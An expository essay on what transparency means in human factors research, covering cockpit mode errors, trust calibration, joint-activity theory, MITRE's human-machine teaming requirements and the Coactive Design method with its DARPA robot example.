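# What transparency means in human factors research on robots and automation

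## Why operators lose track of automation, and three meanings of transparency

Human factors is the study of how people work with machines and how to design machines around their users. In this field, "transparency" is the quality of a robot or automated system that lets the people working with it understand it well enough to do their jobs. Researchers broadly agree that these systems need transparency, but they disagree about whether it consists of the information on a screen, the machine's predictability, or mutual understanding between person and machine.

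*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines automation as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". An autopilot and the process controller in a paper mill both fit this definition. An agent is a robot or software system that chooses some of its own actions to pursue a goal, and the operator is the person who supervises, directs or works alongside it.

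### Supervising a machine with many modes

Much of the early evidence comes from airliners. As computers took over the minute-to-minute flying, pilots shifted to what researchers call supervisory control, in which they give the automation instructions, watch it carry them out, and step in when something changes. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how pilots supervise the flight management system, which can steer an aircraft from takeoff through landing.

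The pilot can give this system more or less of the work. At the highest level, the pilot enters a sequence of targets that define a route, and the computer follows it without further instruction. At a lower level, the pilot dials in a single heading, speed or altitude, and the system reaches and holds it. At the lowest level, the pilot flies by hand. Rankings like this are called levels of automation. They specify how a person and a machine divide the work, but not whether the person can follow what the machine is doing.

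That is difficult because the system also has many modes, which are settings that determine how it controls the aircraft and responds to a given input. Sarter and Woods counted at least five methods, at different levels of automation, just for changing altitude. The system can also switch modes by itself, either when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe configuration.

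Earl Wiener, who surveyed pilots of the first computerised cockpits, used to say that the three most common questions on the automated flight deck were what it is doing, why it is doing that, and what it will do next. Sarter and Woods add a fourth: how in the world did we get into that mode? In Wiener's survey, about 55% of the Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still surprised them. When Sarter and Woods put the same statement to Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, about two thirds agreed, and 45% agreed that the system had modes and features they did not understand. These figures may be too high, because only 135 of the 887 pilots they surveyed replied, and pilots who had run into problems had more reason to reply. Experience with an earlier computerised cockpit seemed to help, but 42% of the pilots who had it still reported surprises, compared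 with 72% of those who did not.

### Mode errors and automation surprises

A mode error happens when someone acts in a way that suits one mode while the device is in another. The early examples came from word processors, where someone who types a correction in overwrite mode, thinking the program is in insert mode, erases the text that follows. A mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input depending on the mode. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, therefore insist that it is neither simply human error nor a machine failure.

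Losing track of the automation in an aircraft can be fatal. In Sarter and Woods's account of the 1990 crash at Bangalore, the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had entered earlier. Because the aircraft was so close to that earlier target, the selection put it into a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle and the automation holds the chosen speed by pitching the aircraft, ignoring any altitude limits in the flight plan. The aircraft sank fast and hit the ground short of the runway. The crew worked out what had happened about ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle. Sarter and Woods think the pilot probably did not know how close he was to the earlier target, so he expected no mode change and had little reason to look for one.

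Bangalore is also an example of an automation surprise, the broader category, in which the automation acts, or fails to act, in a way the crew did not expect. Before the surprise, the crew can be wrong about what the automation is doing for some time without noticing. Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's understanding of it is incomplete, and feedback about its present and future behaviour is weak. They also found that crews generally discovered the mismatch when the aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down, or through an altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays. By then there may be little time to correct the problem.

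Surveys and accident reports depend on memory and reconstruction, so Sarter and Woods also ran an experiment. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated mission with events designed to test their knowledge of the automation. In one event they had to abort the takeoff, and 65% did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling thrust, so they did not disconnect it. Some could describe the settings correctly afterwards but had not used that knowledge during the event. Only four of the twenty managed the automation completely correctly, and one of the four said he had just been trying to follow standard procedure. Later, when air traffic control told them to break off an automatic approach, most pilots knew only one of the several ways to disengage the mode, and fourteen believed in at least one inappropriate method.

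The simulator study was small, with twenty pilots on a part-task simulator, and its scenario was designed to expose weak spots. Still, its results were consistent with the surveys and the training observations. Sarter and Woods traced the trouble to pilots' "buggy" mental models and to opaque indications in the cockpit. Much of the later disagreement about transparency is over which of these problems to fix.

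### Situation awareness, mental models and trust

The standard term for what the Bangalore crew lacked is situation awareness. In the theory of human factors researcher Mica Endsley, this is a person's knowledge of the state of a changing environment, and it has three levels. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, summarise them as perceiving the basic elements, comprehending what those elements mean together, and projecting what will happen in the near future. A pilot in open descent can read the name of the mode on the display (perception) without realising that the engines are at idle and the altitude limits no longer apply (comprehension), or that the aircraft will come down short of the runway (projection).

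A mental model is a person's lasting understanding of how a system works, as distinct from knowledge of its present state. It carries over from one flight to the next, while situation awareness can be out of date within seconds. The two depend on each other, since a pilot can't tell what "open descent" implies without some idea of how that mode flies the aircraft. But a good mental model does not guarantee awareness. The pilots who could explain the throttle settings only in the debriefing had the knowledge but didn't apply it when they needed it.

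Operators rarely understand a complex system completely, and according to Lee and See, trust makes up for part of what they don't understand. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust influences whether people rely on automation but doesn't determine it, since an operator may trust a system and still lack the time to switch it on.

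Safety depends on whether trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches what the system can do. When people trust a system beyond its abilities, they are likely to misuse it. Parasuraman and Riley define misuse as overreliance that can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust is likely to lead to disuse, in which people neglect automation that would have helped them. For instance, some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit.

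False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley attribute many of them to designers who overlook how rare the condition the alarm detects is. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in a thousand, and the alarm always catches it but also sounds on 1% of healthy flights. Crews will hear about ten false alarms for every true one. A crew that learns to ignore such an alarm is responding sensibly to experience, but will probably ignore the true alarms too.

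Trust can also be too coarse. Lee and See use "functional specificity" for trust that differs between the parts and modes of a system according to what each can do. A pilot might be right to trust the flight management system to hold an altitude and right to be wary of one of its descent modes. A single level of trust in the whole system would be wrong for one of these functions.

Transparency should therefore lead operators to trust a machine as much as its reliability warrants, not simply to trust it more. Chen and colleagues say that if an interface reveals that an agent is unreliable, an operator who understands the information should trust the agent less. They count it as a success when the operator accepts a correct recommendation or overrides and corrects a wrong one. A rise in trust scores after a redesign is not evidence of transparency unless we also know how reliable the agent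 was.

### Three readings of the word

Readers who come from computing may know "transparent" in nearly the opposite sense. Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues point out in *Robots and Transparency* (2019) that in computing the word describes a process or interface that works without the user being aware of it. An autopilot that quietly changes mode is transparent in that sense, and such quiet changes worry human factors researchers. Sarter and Woods note that cockpit designers may have reduced or removed cues, such as moving throttles and noise, that once helped pilots follow what the aircraft was doing. The older ideal still has some influence in robotics. Felzmann and colleagues cite Fischer's argument that assistive robots might impede natural interaction with their users if they reveal too much about their information processing.

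Human factors researchers use "transparency" in at least three senses. In the first, a system is transparent if its displays give the operator, during the task, the information needed to work out what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Chen and colleagues take a similar view when they define agent transparency as a quality of an interface. This definition is practical because a design team can change a display and check what it shows. The difficulty is that the cockpits in these studies already displayed the active modes. Sarter and Woods describe the indications as raw data, scattered over several displays, which the pilot had to find, combine and interpret. A stricter test could require that operators actually take in the information, but it would then measure their understanding rather than the display.

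The second meaning is predictability. A system is transparent if an operator with normal training can correctly anticipate what it will do next, whatever its displays show. By this definition, reducing the number and complexity of modes can make a system more transparent without adding information. Sarter and Woods put this remedy first among theirs. But predictions that work in routine conditions can fail in the unusual situations where operators most need them, and an operator may predict a machine's next move from habit without knowing why the machine makes it.

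The third reading is mutual understanding between partners. A human-machine team is transparent if each side knows enough about the other's state, intentions and reasoning to notice a mismatch and correct it. Some of the simulator pilots behaved as if they already had such a partner. They entered a new target for the flight path, did not activate a mode to reach it, and were surprised when the aircraft carried on as before. A human colleague would have understood what they wanted. Woods and Sarter make a similar comparison for automation that silently compensates for trouble, such as ice on the wings, until it nears the limit of what it can do. In a well-coordinated human crew, the person flying would have mentioned that the aircraft was getting harder to control. This reading does not depend on whether a machine can understand anything in the way a colleague does. It may be enough for the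 system to keep a usable record of what the operator is trying to do and to act on it.

These tests can give different results for the same event. At Bangalore the mode indication was available to the crew, so the system might pass a lenient version of the display test. It would fail the predictability test, since the pilot apparently did not expect his selection to change the mode. It would also fail the test of mutual understanding, because the automation could not detect that he had not intended an open descent. A designer who adopts the first meaning of transparency will work on the mode display, and one who adopts the second will reduce the number of ways to enter the mode. The third suggests something like the "management by consent" that Sarter and Woods discuss, under which every member of the team, human or machine, has to agree to an input before it takes effect. They have doubts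 about it, because automation is supposed to reduce the operator's workload and checking every input would add to it.

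## Observability and directability in joint-activity theory

The pilots Sarter and Woods studied lost track of the automation even though its settings were on the displays in front of them. Researchers in cognitive systems engineering, who study people and machines as one working system, treat this as a kind of coordination failure that also occurs between people. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, object to the habit of attributing such failures to "human error". In their view, many of these systems work adequately only because resourceful people make up for uncommunicative and uncooperative machines.

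Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argue that automation can be a team player only if designers build in observability and directability from the beginning. Observability means that people can see what the automation is doing and what it will do next, relative to the state of the process it controls. Directability means that people can redirect its activities fluently when they see a need to step in.

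Observability is the closer of the two terms to "transparency", though not a synonym. It includes what the machine will do next, so it covers some of what other researchers call predictability. Directability gives the operator no information, but Christoffersen and Woods treat it as equally important because they are asking what makes a machine a good partner, and being easy to understand is only part of that.

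### Why available data is not enough

In control theory, "observability" also means how well someone could infer a system's internal states from its outputs. Hebert's *Data Availability Isn't Observability*, a post about monitoring software, contrasts this with the definition from cognitive systems engineering, which is "feedback that provides insight into a process", together with the work needed to extract meaning from the available data. The control-theory definition leaves out this work, so a cockpit can meet it but fall short of the cognitive systems engineering definition if a busy pilot has to combine readings from several screens to learn what the autopilot is doing.

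Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, point out that marathon runners can have resting heart rates below the alarm thresholds that many hospitals use, so their alarms go off constantly. A nurse who sees only the alarm and an accurate heart rate has to work out whether the patient is in danger. If the monitor also shows the patient's usual resting rate, the nurse can tell at a glance that the threshold is wrong for this patient. Jalaeian and colleagues also recommend showing past and expected future values, so people can see how fast something is changing and whether it is departing from the forecast. They want designers to arrange data so that an abnormal event looks different from a normal one, even to someone who can't yet say what is wrong.

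Adding data can make a system less observable because signals compete for attention and can mask each other. Jalaeian and colleagues warn that a signal's presence doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice or understand it. Woods, Patterson and colleagues call data overload a "generic and tremendously difficult problem" in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* A designer who responds to every automation surprise by adding another indicator may therefore make the next surprise more likely.

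### The agreement behind joint activity

Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) give the fullest explanation of why observability and directability matter so much, in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*. They start from the psychologist Herbert Clark's work on conversation, in which two people have to take turns, hold each other's attention and keep checking that they have understood each other. They extend this work to relay races, driving in traffic and coaching high school football, and then to automation.

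Joint activity is work in which the parties intend to coordinate and each one's actions depend on the other's. Two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are not playing a duet. Two researchers who each write half a paper and then paste the halves together are working in parallel. (Coactive Design later made this dependence between the parties the starting point of a design method.)

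People who enter a joint activity also enter what Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to do the extra work that coordination requires. Each party agrees to relax some of its own short-term goals for the sake of longer-term ones, to look for and repair misunderstandings, and to warn the others before dropping out.

An example adapted from Cohen and Levesque illustrates the compact. Bob wants to drive home from a party but doesn't know the way, so he follows Alice, who does. If the two have agreed to drive in convoy, Alice will slow down, avoid complicated shortcuts and signal before heading off alone. If a third person made the arrangement and Bob isn't sure that Alice accepted it, he may decide she is lost and give up when she turns down several side streets. Bob has the same view of Alice's car in both cases, but what he can conclude from it depends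 on whether he believes they have an agreement.

Besides the compact, Klein and colleagues list three requirements for coordination. One is interpredictability: each party can predict the others reasonably well and takes responsibility for being predictable too. This includes estimating how long a partner's task will take and how hard it is. Shared procedures help, partly because they make inaction informative. If a colleague normally responds to a problem by starting a particular step, and hasn't started it, the problem is probably absent.

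The parties also need common ground, which is the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. Common ground lets a relay runner say "stick" and have the next runner reach back for the baton. It comes from what the parties knew beforehand, what has happened since they began, and what they can see of the present state of the work. Klein and colleagues describe it as a process of communicating, testing, updating and repairing. Common ground erodes continually because people see different data and interpret the same events differently. In this account, observability helps support common ground, but an operator who can see everything a machine is doing may still be wrong about its goal.

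The remaining requirement is directability, each party's ability to redirect the others as conditions and priorities change. Partners who share a workspace aren't coordinating if nothing one does affects how the other performs the task.

### How common ground breaks down

Clark describes communication as a ladder in which the recipient of a message has to attend to it, perceive its contents, understand it and then act on it. Inferring the lower steps from the higher ones is usually safe, since someone who acts on a message has probably read it. Inferring higher steps from lower ones is risky, because the recipient may not have read a message that arrived.

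Klein and colleagues think many coordination failures result from one sequence of mistaken inferences, which they call the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. One party believes the other has certain information. The second party lacks it and doesn't know it is expected to have it, so it doesn't ask. The first party takes the lack of a question as confirmation, and interprets everything the second does on that false assumption until something happens that makes no sense.

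A later simulator study by Sarter and Woods, which Klein and colleagues retell, shows the same pattern between pilots and automation. A pilot preparing to descend receives clearance to land on runway 24 left, with altitude limits at several points along the way, and enters both into the flight management system. Ground equipment then fails, and air traffic control moves the landing to the parallel runway, 24 right. The pilot enters the new runway. The system acknowledges the change and starts to act on it.

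The automation also deletes the altitude limits, because its designers made it discard earlier entries when a new one arrives. The limits still apply, and a human colleague would have kept to them. The only sign of the deletion is that two indications disappear from the display. Of eighteen experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what had happened. The other fourteen noticed at some point, but twelve of them could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits.

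This fits the sequence closely. The pilot assumes that the system still has the limits, but it no longer does. Nothing in its software marks them as missing, so it issues no query. The pilot takes this silence, as he would a colleague's, to mean that nothing has gone wrong.

More than one design fault contributed. The deletion was barely observable, since the pilot had to notice that something was missing. It was predictable only to a pilot who knew the system's fixed rule and remembered it during a busy descent. Most of the pilots who did discover the deletion could not correct it in time. Some may have noticed too late, and others may have struggled with the controls. The counts don't separate these explanations, but the twelve show that a pilot can discover a problem and still be unable to correct it.

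### The challenges that bear on transparency

Later in 2004, Klein, Feltovich, Bradshaw and Woods followed their common-ground chapter with a list of ten challenges for making automation a team player, written with Robert Hoffman. Four of the challenges concern transparency only indirectly. They require an agent to take part in a Basic Compact, negotiate goals, support a collaborative approach to planning, and help limit the effort that coordination takes. The other six concern what the partners can know about each other and what they can do about it.

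An agent needs an adequate model of what the other participants intend and are doing, given the state of the joint work. The model should include whether they are having trouble, whether they are on a standard path, where they are stuck, and how they have adapted to a disruption. Even a modest model could have prevented the runway problem. The system only had to record that the altitude limits came from air traffic control and did not depend on the choice of runway.

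To keep such a model up to date, an agent has to interpret the signals people give. People learn a good deal from a colleague's pause or hurried pace. Klein and colleagues noted in 2004 that few agents were designed to read such signals with any real understanding. Some researchers were trying to infer operators' mental states from physiological measurements. Charles Billings and David Woods, an author of the chapter, doubted that this would help much, because machines lack so many of the skills people use to coordinate.

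The challenge of mutual predictability involves a trade-off with adaptability. People readily hand tasks to simple mechanisms whose behaviour they can anticipate, but the more an agent can adapt to new circumstances, the harder it is to anticipate. If it adapts to an operator's way of working, it can become harder for the operator to follow, and he may become reluctant to change his own habits for fear of confusing matters further.

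Klein and colleagues hope to make agents directable through what they call policies, which are rules that limit an agent's behaviour and that people can change while it is running, without rewriting its code. Separate software enforces them, so a faulty or malicious agent can't exempt itself. For example, the supervisor of a warehouse robot could forbid it to enter any aisle where people are working, and lift the rule at the end of the shift. Policies also help with predictability, because the supervisor knows the robot won't enter those aisles even if she doesn't know how it plans its route.

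Agents also have to make their status and intentions obvious, including their targets, capacities, changes of state and upcoming actions. This challenge is closest to the usual meaning of transparency, and meeting it answers Wiener's three questions. Klein and colleagues point out that it contradicts the occasional advice to developers to build systems that users barely notice. People often work out what a colleague is thinking by imagining what they would think in the same position. This usually fails with a machine, so its designers have to provide the information in some other way.

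Finally, agents have to help manage attention. Automation that silently compensates for ice on the wings leaves the crew to discover the trouble, but a stream of minor messages is little better. The usual remedy is an alarm that sounds when some quantity crosses a threshold. Klein and colleagues argue that designers inevitably set the threshold either so early that the alarm becomes a nuisance or so late that the warning is of little use. When designers added a sound to indicate that the automation was active, practitioners usually removed it. Nadine Sarter and her colleagues had more success with tactile cues, which let pilots stay aware of changes in the automation without interrupting their other work.

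Good timing also requires knowing something about what the other person is doing. At NASA's mission control in Houston, controllers who wanted to speak to a colleague on another subsystem first listened to that colleague's voice channel to judge how busy he was and whether their message could wait. Many agents still lack this skill. Surfing Complexity's *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a blog post that applies the ten challenges to recent AI agents, quotes an engineer who complains that agents ask for help opening a juice box with the same urgency as someone with a bleeding finger. This is one engineer's impression, but it describes the same problem as the nuisance alarm.

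### What a display can and cannot do

Transparency requires more than putting the right information on a screen, because a team can share a screen and still lack common ground. The US Department of Defense tried this kind of shared display with the "common operating picture", a single map that shows friendly and enemy forces, aircraft and terrain to everyone in a command post.

Klein and colleagues describe an exercise in which a critical event appeared on the large shared display. The brigade commander had heard about it by radio and saw the change on the screen, but he couldn't tell whether one of his staff had seen it too. He thought it important enough to call the man and point it out. The display had made the information available to both of them, but it gave the commander no evidence that his subordinate had taken it in, so he had to make sure himself. Klein and colleagues accept that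 a common picture can be a useful platform for distributed teams, but they deny that it automatically produces common ground. They warn that it can even create the conditions for a breakdown by encouraging people to assume that everyone has seen what is on it.

On this theory, a tactile cue, a radio call, a familiar procedure, a policy or a simpler set of behaviours may work better than a display, depending on what the partner lacks.

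A machine that people cannot redirect is a poor partner, however much it shows them. Suppose the flight management system had displayed a plain message that it had deleted the altitude limits, but had offered no quick way to restore them. The pilot would have understood the situation and might still have flown through the limits. An off switch would not fully solve this, because it leaves the pilot to do all the automation's work by hand when he has least time for it. This is presumably why Christoffersen and Woods ask for redirection that is fluent, not just possible.

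Directability can reasonably be treated as a separate virtue, with "transparency" referring only to information. But a designer who uses the word this way has to remember that a fully transparent machine can still be bad to work with. The evidence also leaves room for this choice, because Klein and colleagues rely mainly on incidents and observations that they selected to illustrate the theory. These show that such failures happen and how they unfold, but not how common each kind is or how much improving observability would help without a matching improvement in directability.

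### Can a machine be a party to an agreement?

The computer scientist William Clancey objected to the theory's use of vocabulary from human relationships. He argued that coordination between people and software agents is too shallow to count as collaboration or teamwork, because it rests on artificial goals. Real collaboration, in his view, requires a kind of consciousness that lets a participant have a personal project and not just a task. He preferred to call agents "assistants".

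Klein and colleagues conceded in 2004 that no automation, existing or on the horizon, could enter fully into a Basic Compact of the kind people make. They imagined that some future agents might take part as a young child can, with a literal grasp of language, poor anticipation and little sense of nuance. Their example was the online route planner of the time, which could find the fastest or shortest route but not the least confusing one, because that depends on what the traveller already knows of the area. They still use the language of teamwork because they think it helps designers build automation that causes fewer coordination surprises.

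This reply succeeds if the theory is a guide to design. We can see that a flight management system should have kept the altitude limits without settling whether it has projects of its own. But the authors acknowledge that if the machine cannot do its share of noticing and repairing misunderstandings, the person has to do more than half of the work, and the agreement is unequal from the start. Their reply also doesn't address a risk in the metaphor. The runway pilots went wrong because they expected the automation to behave like a colleague, and operators who hear a machine described as a teammate may be more inclined to expect the same.

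### From theory to requirements

These ideas reached working engineers slowly. In *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance*, MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, criticises the military for not systematically applying research on people and automation when it buys systems. To address this, MITRE rewrote the research as requirements, which buyers use to tell contractors what to build.

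The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) groups general requirements under ten themes, four of which come directly from joint-activity theory.

| Theme | What it asks for | Some topics of the requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observability | Insight into what the automated partner is doing, relative to progress on the task | The system's reliability, present activity and intentions |
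| Predictability | Insight into its future intentions, states and activities, and into where the situation is heading | Support for predictable behaviour |
| Directability | Easy ways for people to redirect its resources, activities and priorities | The operator's privilege over system control, constraints on joint problem-solving, choice of level of automation |
| Common ground | Shared beliefs, assumptions and intentions that the team keeps up to date | Goals, progress towards them, roles and the system's capabilities |

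The other six themes are directing attention, exploring possible solutions, adaptability, calibrated trust, information presentation and the design process.

Some requirements don't suit every system, so the guide gives a procedure for adapting them. The design team interviews at least three to five experienced people in each role that will use the system, for about 90 minutes each, with questions linked to the themes. A question about anomalies, for instance, can reveal what operators would need to judge when to trust the automation. The team then codes the interview notes and uses them to write requirements for its system.

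In the guide, McDermott and colleagues define observability as "appropriate transparency into what an automated partner is doing relative to task progress". They define predictability as transparency about the future and call it a forward-looking extension of observability. They do not use the word "transparency" in their definition of directability. For MITRE, transparency is therefore information about the present and the future, and control is a separate requirement.

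The guide's ten themes don't include the Basic Compact. Klein and colleagues describe directability as mutual, but in the guide only people direct the system. The guide explains that people will have insights the system lacks and are ultimately accountable for how it performs, so they must be able to stop it, change its course or take over. The guide largely avoids Clancey's objection because its requirements bind the contractor, so the machine doesn't have to agree to anything.

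Morey, Walli and colleagues (2023) wrote that forty years of design guidance had lacked large-scale impact, partly because researchers had not translated it well enough for designers. Three of that team, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, later wrote the 2025 restatement quoted above. Jalaeian and colleagues reviewed 120 articles and derived fourteen rules of thumb, grouped under five functions a team must perform: detecting events, making sense of them, adapting, shifting perspective and coordinating. Observability appears mainly in the rules on detecting events and making sense of them. Part of directability appears in the rules on adapting, under which the technology should defer to people and be only as assertive as it needs to be.

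They revised the rules twice in response to feedback from practitioners. Eight practitioners first used a preliminary set to evaluate five designs. Thirteen others then each applied the revised set to two technologies, scoring every rule from "clearly violated" to "clearly applied" and explaining their scores. These trials tested whether designers could understand and use the rules, not whether operators work better with a machine that scores well on them.

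## Coactive Design and its three requirements

The fourteen rules of thumb that Jalaeian and colleagues compiled are the same for every technology, so an engineer who accepts them all still has to work out what a particular robot must show its operator. Coactive Design is a method for doing this. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich developed it at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), with colleagues including Catholijn Jonker and Birna van Riemsdijk at Delft University of Technology. Bradshaw and Feltovich had also worked with Klein on joint-activity theory, and the method is meant to make that theory usable for people who write control software. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) complain in *Coactive Design* that lists of teamwork qualities such as "effective communication" give system builders little practical guidance.

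### Why levels of automation were not enough

The most widely cited scale of automation has ten levels. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published it in 1978 after a study of remotely operated underwater robots. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person. A designer who uses the scale looks for the right level for the system.

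Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues raise six objections to this practice in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011). One is that the levels don't form a reliable order. If the computer filters a list of options and the operator has no other source, the computer may have more power over the outcome than the operator, even though fetching the list seems like a lesser task than choosing from it.

A single level also hides the difference between two meanings of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is how far a machine can operate without help, and self-directedness is how free it is from outside control. Johnson and colleagues analyse a version of level 6 in which the computer can do all the task work but acts only on the operator's request and approval. That computer is fully self-sufficient but not at all self-directed. They add that Sheridan and Verplank wrote their table for "a single elemental decisive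 step", and that later researchers extended it to whole missions.

The most important objection for design is that a level doesn't help anyone foresee the effects of a change. Suppose a computer finds several options, shows them to the operator and waits for a request before selecting one. An engineer then lets it select an option without showing them or waiting. Autonomy has gone up on the scale, but the operator has lost a chance to steer the choice, which Johnson and colleagues call a loss of directability. The operator also no longer sees the alternatives, which they call a loss of transparency. Transparency here means roughly what they later call observability.

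### Required and opportunistic dependencies

In Coactive Design, designers ask who depends on whom, and for what, rather than how autonomous the machine should be. The 2014 paper by Johnson and colleagues defines dependence in terms of capacity, which is everything an entity needs to do an activity competently by itself, including knowledge, skills and resources. A robot sent to fetch a can of soda may know where the refrigerator is and how to open it, but have too little battery left for the trip. Because it lacks a required capacity, it is dependent for that activity in that situation.

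"Coactive Design" defines interdependence as "the set of complementary relationships that two or more parties rely on" to manage dependencies in joint activity. Some of these dependencies are required, or "hard", because the work can't be done otherwise. For example, a robot that can't open doors needs someone to open them. Others are opportunistic, or "soft", because each party could manage alone but the work goes better if they help each other. People constantly give this kind of help, for instance by mentioning that they are running late or that it has started to rain.

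Levels of automation leave out soft dependencies, because they treat a machine that can do the task alone as needing nothing from anyone. The IHMC group suspects that soft dependencies separate great teams from good ones. They base this mostly on experience, though a small study gives it some support. In *RT4T*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues had twelve people play a block-collecting game in teams of two to eight, talking freely. The players could have finished without telling each other where they had seen a block or when they had picked one up. Yet such updates typically made up about 60% of what they said, and the share grew when the order of the blocks made the players' work more interdependent.

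Meeting one dependency can create another. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to navigate, for example, then needs a way to control where the dog goes. A designer therefore can't list all the dependencies at the start.

Joint-activity theory had left open which knowledge and assumptions are relevant enough to belong in the partners' common ground. According to the 2014 paper, the dependencies between the partners determine this.

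### Three requirements that run both ways

Partners have to understand and influence each other to manage their dependencies. Johnson and colleagues turn this into three requirements, which they abbreviate as OPD.

Observability means letting others observe "pertinent aspects of one's status" and one's knowledge of the team, the task and the environment. It also includes the ability to notice and interpret others' signals. A robot should show the operator what it is doing and be able to understand what the operator tells it.

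Predictability means that one's actions "should be predictable enough that others can reasonably rely on them" when planning their own. Each party should also take the others' actions into account when planning. Some roboticists distinguish actions that match an observer's expectations from actions that let the observer infer the goal, and call only the first kind "predictable". Johnson and colleagues include both under predictability for simplicity.

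Directability is "one's ability to direct the behavior of others and complementarily be directed by others". It covers orders, suggestions and warnings, so a robot directs its operator when it asks for help or points out a hazard.

The two-way definitions extend an earlier model by Fong, whose 2001 thesis concerned a remotely driven robot that could ask its operator questions such as "Are these rocks?" and "Can I drive through?" If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself. In Fong's model, the person makes up for the robot's weaknesses. Johnson and colleagues add the person's sensing, planning and acting to the model, so that the robot can make up for the person's weaknesses too. They call the relationship symmetric, though they accept that the partners' abilities may be unequal.

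Johnson and colleagues advise designers to provide enough observability, predictability and directability for the relationships the team needs, without trying to maximise any of them.

### The interdependence analysis table

The method's main tool is a table that the designer fills in from left to right. The designer first breaks the task into subtasks, as in ordinary task analysis, and then lists the capacities each subtask needs. A capacity can be knowledge or the ability to sense, recognise, decide or do something.

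The designer next lists the possible ways of sharing the work. In each alternative, one team member performs the work and the others support. A robot and an operator usually have two alternatives, since either can be the performer. The designer gives every member a colour for every capacity, and the meaning of the colour depends on whether the member is performing or supporting.

| Colour | As performer | As supporter |
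| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Can do it | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with perfect reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Must contribute for the work to succeed |
| Red | Has none of the capacity | Cannot help |

The pattern of colours shows where a relationship is possible. A yellow performer beside a yellow supporter indicates an opportunity to make the work more reliable, while an orange supporter indicates a required dependency. If the performer is not green and every supporter is red, the design has a weak point that teamwork cannot compensate for.

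The designer then chooses which relationships to support and derives the three requirements from them. Fong's robot could avoid obstacles, but it was not fully reliable at judging whether it could drive over one. The operator could help with that judgement. The operator must see the obstacle, which is an observability requirement. The operator's answer must change what the robot does, which is a directability requirement. The operator must also be able to count on the robot to ask before it proceeds, which is a predictability requirement.

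Fong met all three requirements with a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. Other solutions would have worked, and the table doesn't determine which one to use. Johnson and colleagues expect this step to remain "more of an art than a science". After building a solution, the designer goes back to the table to check whether the solution has disturbed any other relationship.

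### Picking up a hose

The longest worked example comes from the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot called Atlas, which had to cross rough ground, drive a car, and pick up a hose and connect it to a spigot. To encourage autonomous solutions, the organisers delayed all signals by at least half a second and limited the data teams could send. The IHMC team accepted the penalty for using more data so that its operator could stay involved.

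Here are four parts of the hose task, with the ratings in words.

| Part of the task | Robot | Operator | What the design needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognise the hose | Cannot do it | Finds it easy, given video | A view of the scene, and a way to give the robot the hose's position |
| Take each step towards it | Can do it | Can contribute little to balance because of the delay | A reliable walking algorithm |
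| Position the hand | Can do it, but not always | Can do it, but not always | A view of hand and hose, a preview of what the arm can reach, and a way to correct the hand |
| Check the grasp | Cannot do it | Can do it, given the right view | A view around the hand, a pause before the next action, and a way to try again |

To give the robot the hose's position, the team built a virtual hose that the operator could drag onto the real one in a three-dimensional model of the scene. If the robot's estimate of its own position was off, the virtual hose drifted from the hose in the camera image. This drift made the error observable, and the operator could correct it by dragging the virtual hose back. The operator made 34 such corrections during the five hose runs.

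A virtual arm served a similar purpose for reaching. It showed where the arm would go before the robot moved, and it turned from green to red when the position was impossible. The operator used it for 99% of arm commands. For the remaining 1%, the team had kept the option of moving single joints, and three of the five runs would have failed without that option.

This procedure derives requirements from how the operator and robot divide the work, rather than from a list of things a display should contain. The operator needs a view around the robot's hand because the robot can't check its own grasp. If a later robot could do so reliably, that requirement would weaken or disappear. The operator doesn't need detailed feedback about each footstep for balancing, because they couldn't act on it in time. Two teams with the same robot could therefore arrive at different displays if they divided the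 work differently, and both could be right. Some requirements wouldn't appear on a display at all, such as having the robot pause before it lifts.

### What the demonstrations test

The IHMC team won with 52 of 60 possible points, ahead of Worcester Polytechnic Institute with 39 and MIT with 34, in a field of 26 teams. Its robot still fell 12 times, and Johnson and colleagues attribute the score to the system's ability to recover from trouble. In one driving run, the car left the road and the jolt moved the robot out of position, so the automatic routine for engaging reverse failed. The operator could see what was wrong and engaged reverse another way.

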